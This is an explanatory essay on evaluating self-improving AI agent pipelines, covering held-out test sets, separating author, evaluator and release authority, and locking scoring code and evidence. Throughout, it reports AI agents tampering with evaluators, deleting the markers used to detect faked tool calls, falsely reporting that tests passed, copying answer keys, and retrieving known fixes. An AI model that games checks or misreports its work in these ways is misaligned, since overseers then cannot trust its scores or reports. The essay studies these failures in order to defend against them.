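# Independent validation and held-out evaluation in pipelines that improve AI agents

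## How a self-improving agent pipeline works

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a request by calling software tools and reading the results until it finishes or gives up. In a self-improving agent pipeline, software does part of the work of improving such an agent. This software, usually another language model, studies the agent's failures and proposes changes. The pipeline then tests each changed version and keeps the ones that score well enough. Engineers have long done this work by hand. Automation makes changes easier to produce, but it also makes the quality of the test much more important, because a flawed test now lets bad changes through about as fast as a model can write them.

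In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. When a customer writes that a parcel never came, the agent looks up the order, checks the refund policy, and then refunds the money, refuses, or passes the case to a person. The shop has logged 1,000 past requests for which it knows the right outcome. Each can serve as a task in which the agent gets the original message and order record, and a checking program compares what the agent did with the right outcome. The current version of the agent passes 80% of these tasks.

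The *model* in this agent is only the language model, a very large set of numbers (the weights) set by training. The *harness* is everything around the model that makes it an agent: prompts, tools, memory and control code. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) list seven jobs of a harness, including deciding when the agent stops, choosing what text the model sees at each step and enforcing permissions. A *trace* is the recorded steps of one run. The trace of a refund would contain the customer's message, the order lookup and its result, any error, and the amount paid.

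The *author* proposes a change and the *evaluator* scores it; either can be a person, a model or an ordinary program. A *candidate* is a changed version that has been proposed but not yet released. The *gate* is the rule a candidate must satisfy, such as "passes more tasks than the current version", and *promotion* makes the candidate the current official version.

### One turn of the cycle

The pipeline first runs the current version of the agent, on logged tasks or with live customers, and stores the traces. Next it collects the failures. Suppose 14 of them are refunds where the customer had paid partly with a gift card and the agent sent the whole refund to the bank card. The author reads these traces and proposes a candidate with a new tool that looks up how the customer paid and splits the refund to match. The evaluator runs the candidate on a set of tasks and counts passes. If the count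 satisfies the gate, the candidate becomes the official version and produces the next batch of traces. If not, the pipeline discards it and the author tries something else.

Wei and colleagues write this as $H_k = \text{Update}(H_{k-1}, \mathcal{B}_k)$, where $H_k$ is the harness after round $k$ and $\mathcal{B}_k$ is the batch of runs from the previous harness, with their scores and any feedback. If no candidate is accepted, the harness stays the same ($H_k = H_{k-1}$). Their definition does not allow the update to change the model or the final scoring. A candidate may rewrite the checks that the agent makes on its own work during a run, but not the procedure that decides whether the work was right.

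A pipeline could in principle change any part of an agent. Prompts are the easiest to change because they are only a few lines of text. A pipeline can also add or repair tools, rewrite the control code that decides what happens after an error, or revise the memory that the agent carries from one task to the next. Wei and colleagues count learning a reusable procedure from a log as a revision, but not appending to the log under fixed rules. A pipeline could also retrain the model's weights, but most current ones don't, largely for practical reasons. Many developers use a model through a company's paid interface and have no access to its weights. Retraining also costs money and leaves another copy of the model to store. Finally, a person can read a changed prompt or line of code, but may need separate experiments to understand a change to the weights.

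An agent can improve a lot while its model's weights stay fixed. Wei and colleagues cite results from SpreadsheetBench, a spreadsheet benchmark, in which the small model GPT-5.4-nano rose from 29.89% to 77.58% after an optimizer revised its harness and written instructions. This was slightly higher than the 76.20% scored by the larger GPT-5.5 with a weaker form of optimization.

### From proof to benchmark scores

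The idea of a program that rewrites itself is much older than language models, and its strictest version relies on proof instead of test sets. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may replace any part of its own code, including the part that searches for replacements, but only after proving that the replacement is useful. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function that defines success. A search routine then generates pairs of a proposed rewrite and a proof until it proves that switching now yields higher utility than keeping the current code. The utility of keeping the current code includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a rewrite that passes is the best available given the axioms and the machine's resources, not just an improvement.

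A Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. Schmidhuber acknowledged this limit, which follows from Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. For a language-model agent, proof is impractical long before this limit matters, because nobody has axioms that describe how a model will respond to an angry customer, or whether an extra tool will help or hurt its performance.

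Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the self-rewriting but replaced the proof with a coding benchmark. Their system starts from one simple coding agent that edits its own code. The agent is built on a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), and has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The main benchmark was the human-filtered "Verified" version of SWE-bench, in which an agent tries to fix real problems reported in Python projects and each fix is checked by running tests.

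The system keeps an archive of variants rather than a single current best. In each round it draws parents from the archive at random, with weights that favour high scorers with few offspring. If $\alpha$ is a variant's score and $n$ the number of its working children, the weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

A variant that scores 50% and has four children gets a selection weight of 0.1. One that scores 20% and has no children gets about 0.05, so it is unlikely to be chosen as the next parent but always can be. Once a parent is chosen, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of one of its failed tasks and proposes a general improvement, which the parent implements in its own code. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it doesn't outperform its parent.

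After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks and $22,000, the best variant scored 50.0% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the starting agent. Many of the changes look like ones a human engineer might have made. The file tool gained options to show a range of lines and replace a single passage, and the agent began making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best one. The archive seems to have mattered a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, so that each version built only on the one before, the run reached 23.0%. When they kept it but always built on the top scorer, the run reached 39.7%. Two of the best variant's ancestors had scored below their own parents, so a pipeline that discarded every lower-scoring variant would have lost them.

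This loose rule for entering the archive suits a search but would be a poor one for release. Wei and colleagues separate archiving from release. An archived variant is available for further experiments, but it must also be promoted before it is used on real tasks.

The rise from 20% to 50% may overstate real progress, because the same benchmark tasks supplied the failures for diagnosis, guided the choice of parents and produced the reported score. The diagnosing model's input also included the private tests for the tasks it was studying. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of solutions tailored to those tests. Their second benchmark, Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, gives a better idea of the size of the problem. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, scores rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, a gain of 24 points. On the full benchmark,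 where most tasks had not been used in the search, scores rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points. That is still a large gain, and the agent evolved on SWE-bench also did well on Polyglot, scoring 28.9% although its evolution had not used that benchmark. A program can also raise its score without doing the work, a weakness that proofs don't have. One variant did this in a side experiment by tampering with the means of checking it.

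The Darwin Gödel Machine's design has lasted, but its absolute scores are out of date. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks had entered models' training data, and recommended the harder SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later reported that frontier models' scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

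### A plain industrial loop

Commercial versions tend to be simpler. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex*, a tutorial from May 2026, builds one around an agent that reviews a fictional company's finances before an acquisition. The agent answers five questions, such as what the company's cash burn implies for its financing, and the pipeline saves the five traces. It then adds sample reviewer comments and a model's observations. From these, a language model writes five automated tests (*evals*), one per trace, and a testing tool scores the answers against them. Another program, HALO, reads the traces, comments and results and writes a ranked list of harness changes, which OpenAI's coding agent Codex can then implement. Developers may approve each change or let the system merge and deploy changes automatically.

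In the printed run, the agent passed all five tests. This shows very little, because the model wrote the tests after reading the same five answers they scored. OpenAI advises checking that generated tests are accurate and representative before relying on them, and explains how to run them on a changed agent. But the changed agent would still be tested on five questions that the author of the change had studied closely.

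### Three kinds of task set

The usual remedy is to divide the tasks before development begins. The refund shop shuffles its 1,000 logged tasks and puts 600 in a *development set*, whose traces and results the author may study freely. Another 200 form a *validation set*, which the evaluator uses repeatedly to choose between candidates. The last 200 form the *sealed test set*, which the evaluator scores only once, at the end, and which plays no part in any decision. The validation and test sets are *held-out*, meaning that the author never sees them. For simplicity, this example assumes that the 80% pass rate holds in each set, so the current version passes 480 development tasks and fails 120, and it passes 160 and fails 40 in each held-out set.

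Testing each candidate only on the 120 known failures, which the author set out to repair, would make almost any candidate look better than it is. The current version scores zero on these tasks by definition, so the score can't fall, and some of any rise is luck. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose that 440 of the 600 development tasks always pass, 80 always fail, and 80 pass half the time. A single run then gives, on average, the 480 passes and 120 failures above, with 40 of the inconsistent tasks among the failures. If the *unchanged* agent runs again on those 120 tasks, about 20 of them will pass, raising the score from 0% to 17% with no improvement in the agent. About 20 of the earlier passes would fail if they were rerun too, but a test on known failures leaves them out.

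It also can't show what a change breaks. An agent newly instructed to give customers the benefit of the doubt would approve some refunds that the old version wrongly refused. Each of these is a *fix*, a task that the old version failed and the new one passes. But the new version would also pay claims that the old one rightly refused. A task that goes from pass to fail is a *regression*.

Scoring candidates on all 600 development tasks mostly solves both of these problems, but it doesn't prevent *overfitting*, which is improvement on the development tasks that doesn't carry over to new ones. This can happen because the author has read the traces. To fix the gift-card failures, it might write the tool that splits a refund by payment method, which should work for any order. Or it might add a line to the prompt saying that orders of $60 with a $20 gift card get $40 back on the bank card. If the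 logged failures happen to involve those amounts, both changes score the same on the development set. On 200 tasks that the author hasn't seen, the added line will probably have no effect.

The validation set catches this, at least at first. The sealed set is needed because the validation set is used to choose the winner. When a pipeline picks the best of many candidates by their scores on the same 200 tasks, the winner will tend to be one that happens to suit those tasks. The successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), makes the same distinctions in some experiments. To evolve agents that predict whether conferences will accept research papers, it used training tasks to guide the changes and a validation set to choose parents, and it reserved the test tasks for final scoring. The coding experiments followed the older set-up, which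 has no validation set.

Two more terms come from software engineering. A *regression test* checks that something that used to work still does. A *release candidate* is a version that has passed the tests so far and will go to users unless a final check finds a problem.

*Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that processed 7,000 American tax returns for a network of accounting firms. When accountants repeatedly correct the same field, the pipeline groups the corrections and, after review, turns them into a targeted test. Codex looks for the cause and edits the code, or edits the grader if it is counting harmless differences as errors. It then reruns the targeted test, runs a broader regression suite, and submits the change to engineers, who decide whether to ship it. At launch, a quarter of returns had at least 75%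 of their fields right; six weeks later, 86% did. These were real returns that arrived during the season, which makes the result more convincing than a score on old failures. But the old version wasn't run alongside the new one on the same returns, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better software and how much from a change in the returns.

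## Dividing the work between author, evaluator and release authority

In the tax pipeline, Codex writes a change, a test suite scores it, and engineers decide whether to ship it. The engineers there are the *release authority*, meaning whoever or whatever decides that a tested change becomes the version in use. The release authority applies the gate but may also turn down a candidate that satisfies it. One person could do all three jobs by hand, and in an automated pipeline one model could. The refund shop might instead divide them like this:

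| Role | May read | May write | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The current harness; traces and results from the 600 development tasks | Candidates, in a separate copy of the harness | What to change |
| Evaluator | The candidate's behaviour; all three task sets and their right outcomes | Scores and reports | Whether each task passed |
| Release authority | The proposed change; the evaluator's reports; the record of past releases | The gate; the setting that selects which version serves customers | Whether to promote the candidate, reject it or go back to an older version |

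The gaps in the table matter as much as the entries because they show what each role can't do. The author can't edit the checking program, the evaluator can't repair a candidate it is scoring, and the release authority can't alter a score.

### What goes wrong when two roles merge

An author who is also the evaluator can raise the score by changing the test. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system whose agents extend their own software, gives the examples of an agent that edits its evaluator or weakens the theorem it has to prove. In the refund shop, even an honest author might rewrite the checking program to compare only the total refunded. All 14 gift-card failures would then pass because the agent refunded the right total, although the money went to the wrong card. Graders do make mistakes, and the tax pipeline lets Codex correct them, but somebody other than the author should approve the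 correction.

Google's tool for improving agents follows this rule, at least in part. Melnyk and Dai (2026) write in *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* that whatever proposes a fix never grades it. A separate service does the grading, and a developer approves each change. In their main example, a coding agent examines a trip planner that sometimes ignores a traveller's change of plan. It adds three sentences to the planner's instructions, and the share of cases with an ignored change falls from 21% to 5%. Although the service graded independently, the coding agent had chosen the metrics, written the rubric behind those percentages and ordered the 25 simulated conversations. It had also read the graded conversations before writing the fix.

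When the evaluator is also the release authority, nobody questions a good score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prototype in which one model rated qualities of codebases from 1 to 5 and an optimizer rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to human ones. The optimizer replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. With no rubric to apply, the rating model returned prose without ratings, and the evaluation code silently filled in a 3 for every quality. Since the human average was close to 3, the typical error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the gate promoted the new instructions. The optimizer needed no access to the evaluation code to cause this. A release authority who read the change as well as the score would have seen at once that the rubric was gone. A team that both runs the tests and has to meet a release date also has an incentive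 to rerun a failing candidate until it passes.

If the author is also the release authority, even sound scores may not affect the decision to release. An engineer who has spent a week on the gift-card tool may dismiss newly reported regressions as minor and release it anyway. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system for controlling the documents that AI agents read. In its stricter mode, authors can't publish their own versions, even if they have a reviewer's rank. The server enforces this rule when a document changes status, so a modified user interface can't bypass it.

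### Older versions of the idea

Accountants have long divided duties in this way. A clerk who can both enter a supplier's invoice and approve the payment can pay a supplier that doesn't exist. If one clerk enters invoices and another approves payments, they would have to collude to commit this fraud. NIST, the US standards institute, applies the same reasoning to computer systems in its catalogue of security controls. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces the control, which presents separation of duties as protection against abuse "without collusion" and relies on access controls to enforce it. One of its examples is that the staff who administer access to a system shouldn't also administer its audits.

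Segregation of duties mainly protects against abuse. For engineers of critical software, the larger worry was honest mistakes that a team can't see because it made them. Their answer was *independent verification and validation* (IV&V), in which people outside the development team check that the software matches its specification (verification) and does what its users need (validation). A report on Space Shuttle software, the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, divides independence into three parts:

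- *Technical independence* means that the checkers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. If they have to share a tool with the developers, such as a simulator, they should test it separately in case it hides errors from both teams.
- *Managerial independence* means that a separate organization does the checking and chooses what to examine, by what methods and when.
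- *Financial independence* means that the developers don't control the checkers' budget and can't stop an awkward investigation by moving the money.

NASA's *IV&V Overview* gives the same three parts and attributes them to the IEEE, the engineers' association behind standard 1012 on verification and validation. IEEE (2025) published the current edition, 1012-2024, in August 2025, and its requirements vary with a system's integrity level. NASA funds its IV&V programme from a directorate outside the projects it checks, though projects may also pay for services directly.

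Full independence is expensive, and many projects use less independent arrangements. The National Academies' report gives the Trident submarine programme as an example of full independence, with one naval laboratory writing the software and another checking it. On the Shuttle, the outside checkers reported to NASA at the same level as the developers. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center did not report to the Shuttle programme but got part of its money from it. In the weakest arrangement, which the report considers barely independent, the checkers work beside the developers under the same managers and share their checklists. However, the US Air Force found that the further the checkers were from the developers, the longer their findings took to arrive.

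An agent pipeline can have rough equivalents of technical, managerial and financial independence. The evaluator is technically independent if it reads the agent's output with its own code rather than a parser the author wrote. It is managerially independent if it picks the tasks and metrics, which Google's evaluation service did not do for the trip planner. Financial independence is mostly about the computing budget. If the author can use the whole budget to produce more candidates, the evaluator has to test each one on fewer tasks.

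US bank regulators also required validators to have influence. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), often called SR 11-7, covered the quantitative models that banks use for purposes such as valuing investments and managing capital. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. This depends on their incentives, competence and influence. Validators should generally have no stake in whether a model passes, although developers may do some of the validation if an independent party reviews it. Influence is the easiest of the three to forget in an agent pipeline, but even a well-informed evaluator provides little check if the release authority can ignore their reports.

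SR 11-7 is no longer in force. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge, which now requires expertise, independence and enough standing in the organization to bring about change. But it says the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than the structure of the organization, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following the guidance. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, leaving banks to choose suitable controls. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, says the regulators plan to request information on how banks use AI. SR 11-7 is still a good source for the idea of effective challenge, but it is not a current rule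 for AI agents.

### AgentDevel, step by step

*AgentDevel* (Di Zhang, 2026) builds a division of roles into a working pipeline. It treats an agent as software that goes through releases, with one official version at a time and one candidate per round. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, keeps an archive of variants. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs the AgentDevel pipeline with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

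At the start of a round, the official version attempts every task in the development set while the pipeline saves the traces. If an ordinary program can score the result, for example by running unit tests or checking a format, that score is final.

Next, a language model called the *critic* reads each trace along with the grading rules and any score from a program. It has no access to the agent's prompt, code or tool internals. The critic marks each run as passed or failed, but its verdict counts only when no program could score the run. It also gives each failure a symptom label, such as "missing a required step", and a short description. It is not allowed to explain the cause or suggest a repair. In the refund shop, the critic would read a trace in which $60 went to the bank card although $20 of the payment came from a gift card. It might label this "refund sent to wrong payment method",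 but it could not detect that the prompt never mentions gift cards.

The pipeline then turns these labels into a diagnosis. The model writes and runs scripts that count the symptoms, look for the conditions that trigger them and pull out typical examples. It writes new scripts each round, using the previous round's as a reference. For the shop, a script would find the 14 gift-card failures and show that they share a payment method. An engineer who doubts the count can read the script and rerun it.

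The model uses the diagnosis to write a single release candidate, which may change prompts, code or tool wrappers and comes with a statement of the symptoms it should fix. The gate reruns the development set and compares the candidate with the previous version task by task. It gives most weight to regressions and checks that the fixes are mainly for the stated symptoms. When further rounds bring little improvement, the final version runs once on a sealed test set.

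Zhang reports large gains on four benchmarks. The score rose from 11.0% to 22.0% on SWE-bench Lite and from 15.0% to 30.0% on SWE-bench Verified. On WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on realistic websites, success rose from 17.0% to 35.5%, and on StableToolBench, a test of tool use, the win rate rose from 54.0% to 73.5%. But the starting agents were weak. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent scored 20.0% on SWE-bench Verified with a much older Claude model, so some of AgentDevel's gains may have been easy. Zhang also takes competing systems' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning those systems under the same conditions.

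The better evidence about roles is an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time to see what the part contributes. Zhang ran it on WebArena, with the same starting agent, data and budget in each case:

| Version of the pipeline | Test score | Development pass rate | Fixes | Regressions | Regression rate | Candidates rejected | Bad releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
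| Full AgentDevel | 34.2% | 78.5% | 214 | 18 | 3.1% | 42% | 0 |
| Critic can see the agent's design | 32.5% | 83.5% | 205 | 40 | 6.7% | 58% | 0 |
| No scripted diagnosis | 31.8% | 74.0% | 150 | 22 | 3.9% | 63% | 0 |
| No gate | 35.0% | 81.0% | 230 | 95 | 14.8% | – | 4 |

The second row is the most relevant to the separation of roles. When the critic could read the agent's prompt and code, the regression rate more than doubled, and the development pass rate rose by 5 points while the test score fell by 1.7, which is a sign of overfitting. Zhang attributes this to evaluation and implementation becoming entangled. For instance, a critic that has read the prompt may describe a failure as a missing instruction, which encourages the author to add a line for that one case.

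The last row is harder to interpret. Without the gate, the pipeline promoted four releases whose regressions exceeded a preset limit (Zhang doesn't give the limit), yet the final agent scored slightly higher on the test set. The gate therefore seems to have improved stability but not the average score. That stability may be worth having, because a shop's customers will notice if refunds that worked last week stop working. But the comparison is biased in the gate's favor. The gate rejects candidates that break too many development tasks, and the table then counts how many development tasks the promoted candidates broke, so a low number is almost guaranteed. Counting regressions on held-out tasks would have been a much better test.

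The results also call for caution because the paper has a single author, reports no error bars and doesn't state the size of its test set. If the test set had 400 tasks, the choice of tasks alone would give each score a standard error of about 2.4 points, which is more than the difference between 34.2 and either 32.5 or 35.0. The full pipeline's WebArena score is 35.5% in the main results but 34.2% in the ablation. This unexplained 1.3-point difference is larger than the 0.8-point difference between having a gate and not having one.

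The counts of fixes and regressions are also inconsistent with the development pass rates. Starting from the same agent and tasks, the full pipeline had 196 more fixes than regressions and the version without a gate had only 135 more, so the full pipeline should have finished with the higher pass rate. It finished with the lower one. Some tasks may have changed result between reruns of the same version, or Zhang may have counted fixes and regressions differently.

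The most worrying result is that the full pipeline passes 78.5% of the tasks it was developed on but 34.2% of the new ones. The critic may have produced the first figure and WebArena's stricter checks the second, but Zhang doesn't say so. If the two figures are comparable, the agent overfitted badly even with a blind critic, and the gate could not have detected this because it also runs on the development set. In the refund shop, this would mean promoting candidates based on the same 600 tasks whose traces the author had studied, and leaving the 200 validation tasks unused. I would give some weight to the direction of the critic result but very little to its size.

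### One model in several roles

AgentDevel uses a single model for its language-model work, and Zhang acknowledges that the critic may share that model's biases. A reader could reasonably object that the roles are separate in name only. Whether the objection holds depends on what the pipeline separates, which can be the information each role receives, the actions it can take or the judgement it applies.

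Even when the same model writes and evaluates the work, evaluating it in a fresh conversation can make the ratings more accurate. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write code patches and rate their correctness from 0 to 10. They measured the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, where 0.5 is guessing. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated its patch in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when it rated the patch one turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it did both in the same reply. Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference, so its leniency toward its own patches seems to come from having the earlier work in the conversation.

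Evidence from a different task is weaker. Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) compared ways of finding 150 known errors in 30 pieces of work and reported that a model did better in a fresh session than in the one that produced the work. A later reanalysis, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), gave F1 scores of 28.6% for the fresh session and 27.1% for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. A fresh session is easy to add, so a pipeline may as well use one, but it shouldn't rely on that alone.

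How much a reviewer should know about a system's design depends on the reviewer's job. A critic that only describes behaviour doesn't need to know the design. By contrast, *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a pipeline for recommender systems in which an Assembler writes research proposals and an Auditor reviews them in a separate context, but both receive the details of the existing system. The review caught a draft that targeted a different prediction task from the one it was supposed to repair, which a reviewer who knew nothing of the design would probably have missed.

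An evaluator may also need information that the author doesn't supply. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes an evaluator that runs on its own schedule and reads the business database, version history and web analytics directly, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's own reports of improvement. The refund shop's evaluator should likewise check the payment record rather than the agent's closing message to the customer.

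Separate permissions don't require a second model. In PROCTOR, the system that Wahi built after failures like the gutted rubric, every role runs on one family of models. A Critic diagnoses failures, an Optimizer drafts a patch and a Teacher grades the text of the patch. None of them has any tools, so none can read an answer key or apply a change. A fourth component, the Orchestrator, runs the tests and applies patches. It may apply a patch only if the patch passes a set of mechanical checks and the Teacher approves, and the Teacher can't overrule a failed check. The patch stays only if the pass rate on the training cases doesn't fall.

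PROCTOR still combines the evaluator with the release authority, because its Orchestrator both measures candidates and applies them. The Orchestrator's rule for keeping a patch relies on training cases, much as AgentDevel's gate does. The Optimizer gets up to three attempts and can see the Teacher's objections, and Wahi acknowledges that it may learn to satisfy the Teacher without getting better at the task. Wahi's evidence comes from running the system in production, without a controlled comparison, so it can't show how many failures the division of roles prevented.

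The objection is right that separating the roles does not produce separate judgement. Suppose the model has wrongly learned that gift-card money should always go back to a bank card. It will write this into the prompt as author and approve the result as evaluator, even if the evaluator works in a fresh conversation and cannot edit anything. Segregation of duties works among clerks because fraud would require them to collude, but two copies of a model can make the same mistake without colluding. Using a different model as evaluator offers only limited protection, since models share many errors. The shop's checking program protects it better, by comparing each payment with an outcome already known to be right. For a new kind of request with no known outcome, a person would need to decide the right one.

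## Keeping the evaluator and its data out of the author's reach

The refund shop's checking program protects the pipeline only if the author can't change it or read the answers it uses. Assigning the roles doesn't ensure this. If the author is a coding agent with write access to the checking program's folder, it can edit the program even when a rule forbids it.

*Reward hacking* means raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure. An author can do this by changing something the score depends on, such as the scoring code. The score can also rise through *leakage*, in which held-out tasks or their answers reach the author or the agent under test. Both can happen without any intention to cheat. For example, an author might tidy up a file without knowing that the evaluator relies on it.

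### Two locks for two routes

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measures tampering and leakage separately. In its benchmark, an agent tries to improve a small machine-learning program. Each run starts with a fresh folder containing a training script, an evaluation script and data split into training, validation and test sets. The agent edits the files, the benchmark runs them, and software logs each edit and each data file opened. The three tasks are predicting credit risk, classifying images, and classifying text as positive or negative.

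The four sets of rules differed in what they locked. Under the open rules, the agent could edit the evaluation script, and its training code could read the test data. The first lock computed the score with a clean copy of the scoring code from outside the folder. The second stopped training code from reading the test data. Atinafu and Cohen tried each lock alone and then both together, first against scripted attacks that attempted both routes, and then with agents that had only been told to improve the score. The results were the same for both language models:

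| Rules | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted leakage succeeded | Unscripted runs with a false score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Clean scoring code only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked only | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both locks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scripted results follow almost directly from the design, because each lock closes the route it was built to close. They are still a useful warning to teams that think one lock is enough. The unscripted results are more surprising, because the agents tried to alter the evaluator in about half of their runs without being told to cheat. The log recorded no attempts to read test data.

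Locking the scoring code raised the median running time of the unscripted agents by 25–31%. With control agents that edited nothing, both locks together added only about 2%. No control run was wrongly counted as cheating. In 11 of the controls' 240 runs under the open rules, the reported score differed from the trusted one, but Atinafu and Cohen didn't count a mismatch as cheating without evidence of tampering or leakage.

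The models were TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) and Qwen1.5-7B (about 7 billion), both tiny by 2026 standards. A model that small may alter an evaluation script by mistake. The 50% figure also pools two agent designs with equal numbers of runs, so one design may have altered the evaluator every time and the other never. The absence of leakage is even less likely to hold for stronger models, which are better at finding things. The log could also miss files opened by programs that the training script started.

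### Evidence that the agent produces itself

Locking the scoring code doesn't help if the code relies on records that the candidate can change. This happened in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. When the agent's context grew very long, the underlying model sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text. In one case it reported that tests had passed although it had run none.

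Zhang and colleagues used the system to evolve agents that did not imitate tool calls. The agent's code logged special markers whenever it really used a tool, and a checker searched the model's own text for those markers. Any marker found there meant that the model was imitating a tool call. Each variant attempted three SWE-bench tasks and received a score from 0 to 2.

Over 150 rounds, one variant reached 1.67 by honest means. Its ancestors had tried methods such as deleting tool output from the text when no tool had run. Another variant scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it still made false reports. The checker couldn't detect them because the variant had removed the markers it relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone.

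Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agent. This helped somewhat, because the agent gamed the check more often when it could see the code. But the markers were in the agent's own code, which it had to be free to edit. The agent replaced them with a tidier record of the same events, so the change also looked harmless. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) draws the general lesson that a pipeline must protect both the scorer and the evidence that reaches it.

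Similar edits may be common. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to examine the code changes from several published systems. The model flagged at least one suspect edit in 63.1% of rounds for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 73.6% for its successor, Hyperagents. The final best agents still contained an average of 3.5 and 5.2 flagged edits, respectively, some from the first ten rounds.

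These figures probably exaggerate the amount of cheating. Wang and colleagues count incomplete records and results credited to the wrong version as tampering, even if they don't raise the score. In tests with planted edits, the auditor caught 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If errors were independent at that rate, a round with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. The harmless test edits closely resembled bad ones, though, so ordinary edits may cause fewer alarms. The locations of the flagged edits are more informative than their number. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% of the flagged edits involved the recording of results, and a check of the scoring code alone would miss these.

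### Answers that the agent can look up

Larger models read the answers when they can. In early runs of the system that became PROCTOR, the agents under test had file tools and worked in folders that still held old evaluation results. Wahi found that they opened these files and copied the expected answers. One agent passed all 47 cases in a contract-review suite, but only 68.1% in a clean workspace without tools. Losing the tools may explain part of the drop, but the agent can't have earned the perfect score honestly, because an error in the answer key meant that one case required it to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation.

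Wahi now plants impossible cases and investigates when an agent gets a perfect score. It would be safer to investigate whenever an agent passes any impossible case, because an agent that copies only some of the answers will not score 100%.

Public benchmarks are harder to keep out of an agent's reach because their answers are often online. The tasks in SWE-bench Pro are real bugs that developers have since fixed, so an agent may find the fix on the web or in a later version of the project's history. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that Cursor, which makes coding tools, had a model read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. The model judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. Cursor then hid the project history until scoring and blocked network access except for installing software packages. It ran the same tests on SWE-bench Multilingual,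 which covers several programming languages.

| Model | Benchmark | Usual set-up | Strict set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Opus 4.6 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.6 also lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro. The newer Opus model gained far more from the open set-up than the older one did, although OpenAI's recent models generally had smaller gaps. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, so the company was not simply making its competitors look bad.

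A model that looks up a fix might still have been able to find it alone. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro were retrieved, they account for about 55 points of its score, but the strict set-up lowered its score by only 14, so it could apparently have solved most of those bugs anyway. Some of the drop may also come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation. Jain adds that the gaps depend on the prompt, and that attempts to look up the answer increased when the model was prompted to keep working without stopping.

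Leakage can also change which agent scores higher. Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual by 2.8 points in the usual set-up but lost by 4.5 in the strict one. If these had been two versions of one agent, a gate using the usual set-up would have promoted the weaker version.

The refund shop could make this mistake without any agent trying to cheat. Its tasks are old requests, and its payment database now shows how the staff settled them. The new gift-card tool looks up how a customer paid, so it might also return the refund the customer later received. The candidate could then copy the right split instead of working it out. The evaluator should supply the order and payment records as they stood when the customer made the request.

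### What to lock

For each evaluation, the pipeline should fetch the scoring code from a clean copy that neither the author nor the candidate can write to. The evidence needs the same protection. In the refund shop, the evaluator could run a test version of the payment system and read the refunds from it, so that a candidate couldn't change its score by editing its own logs.

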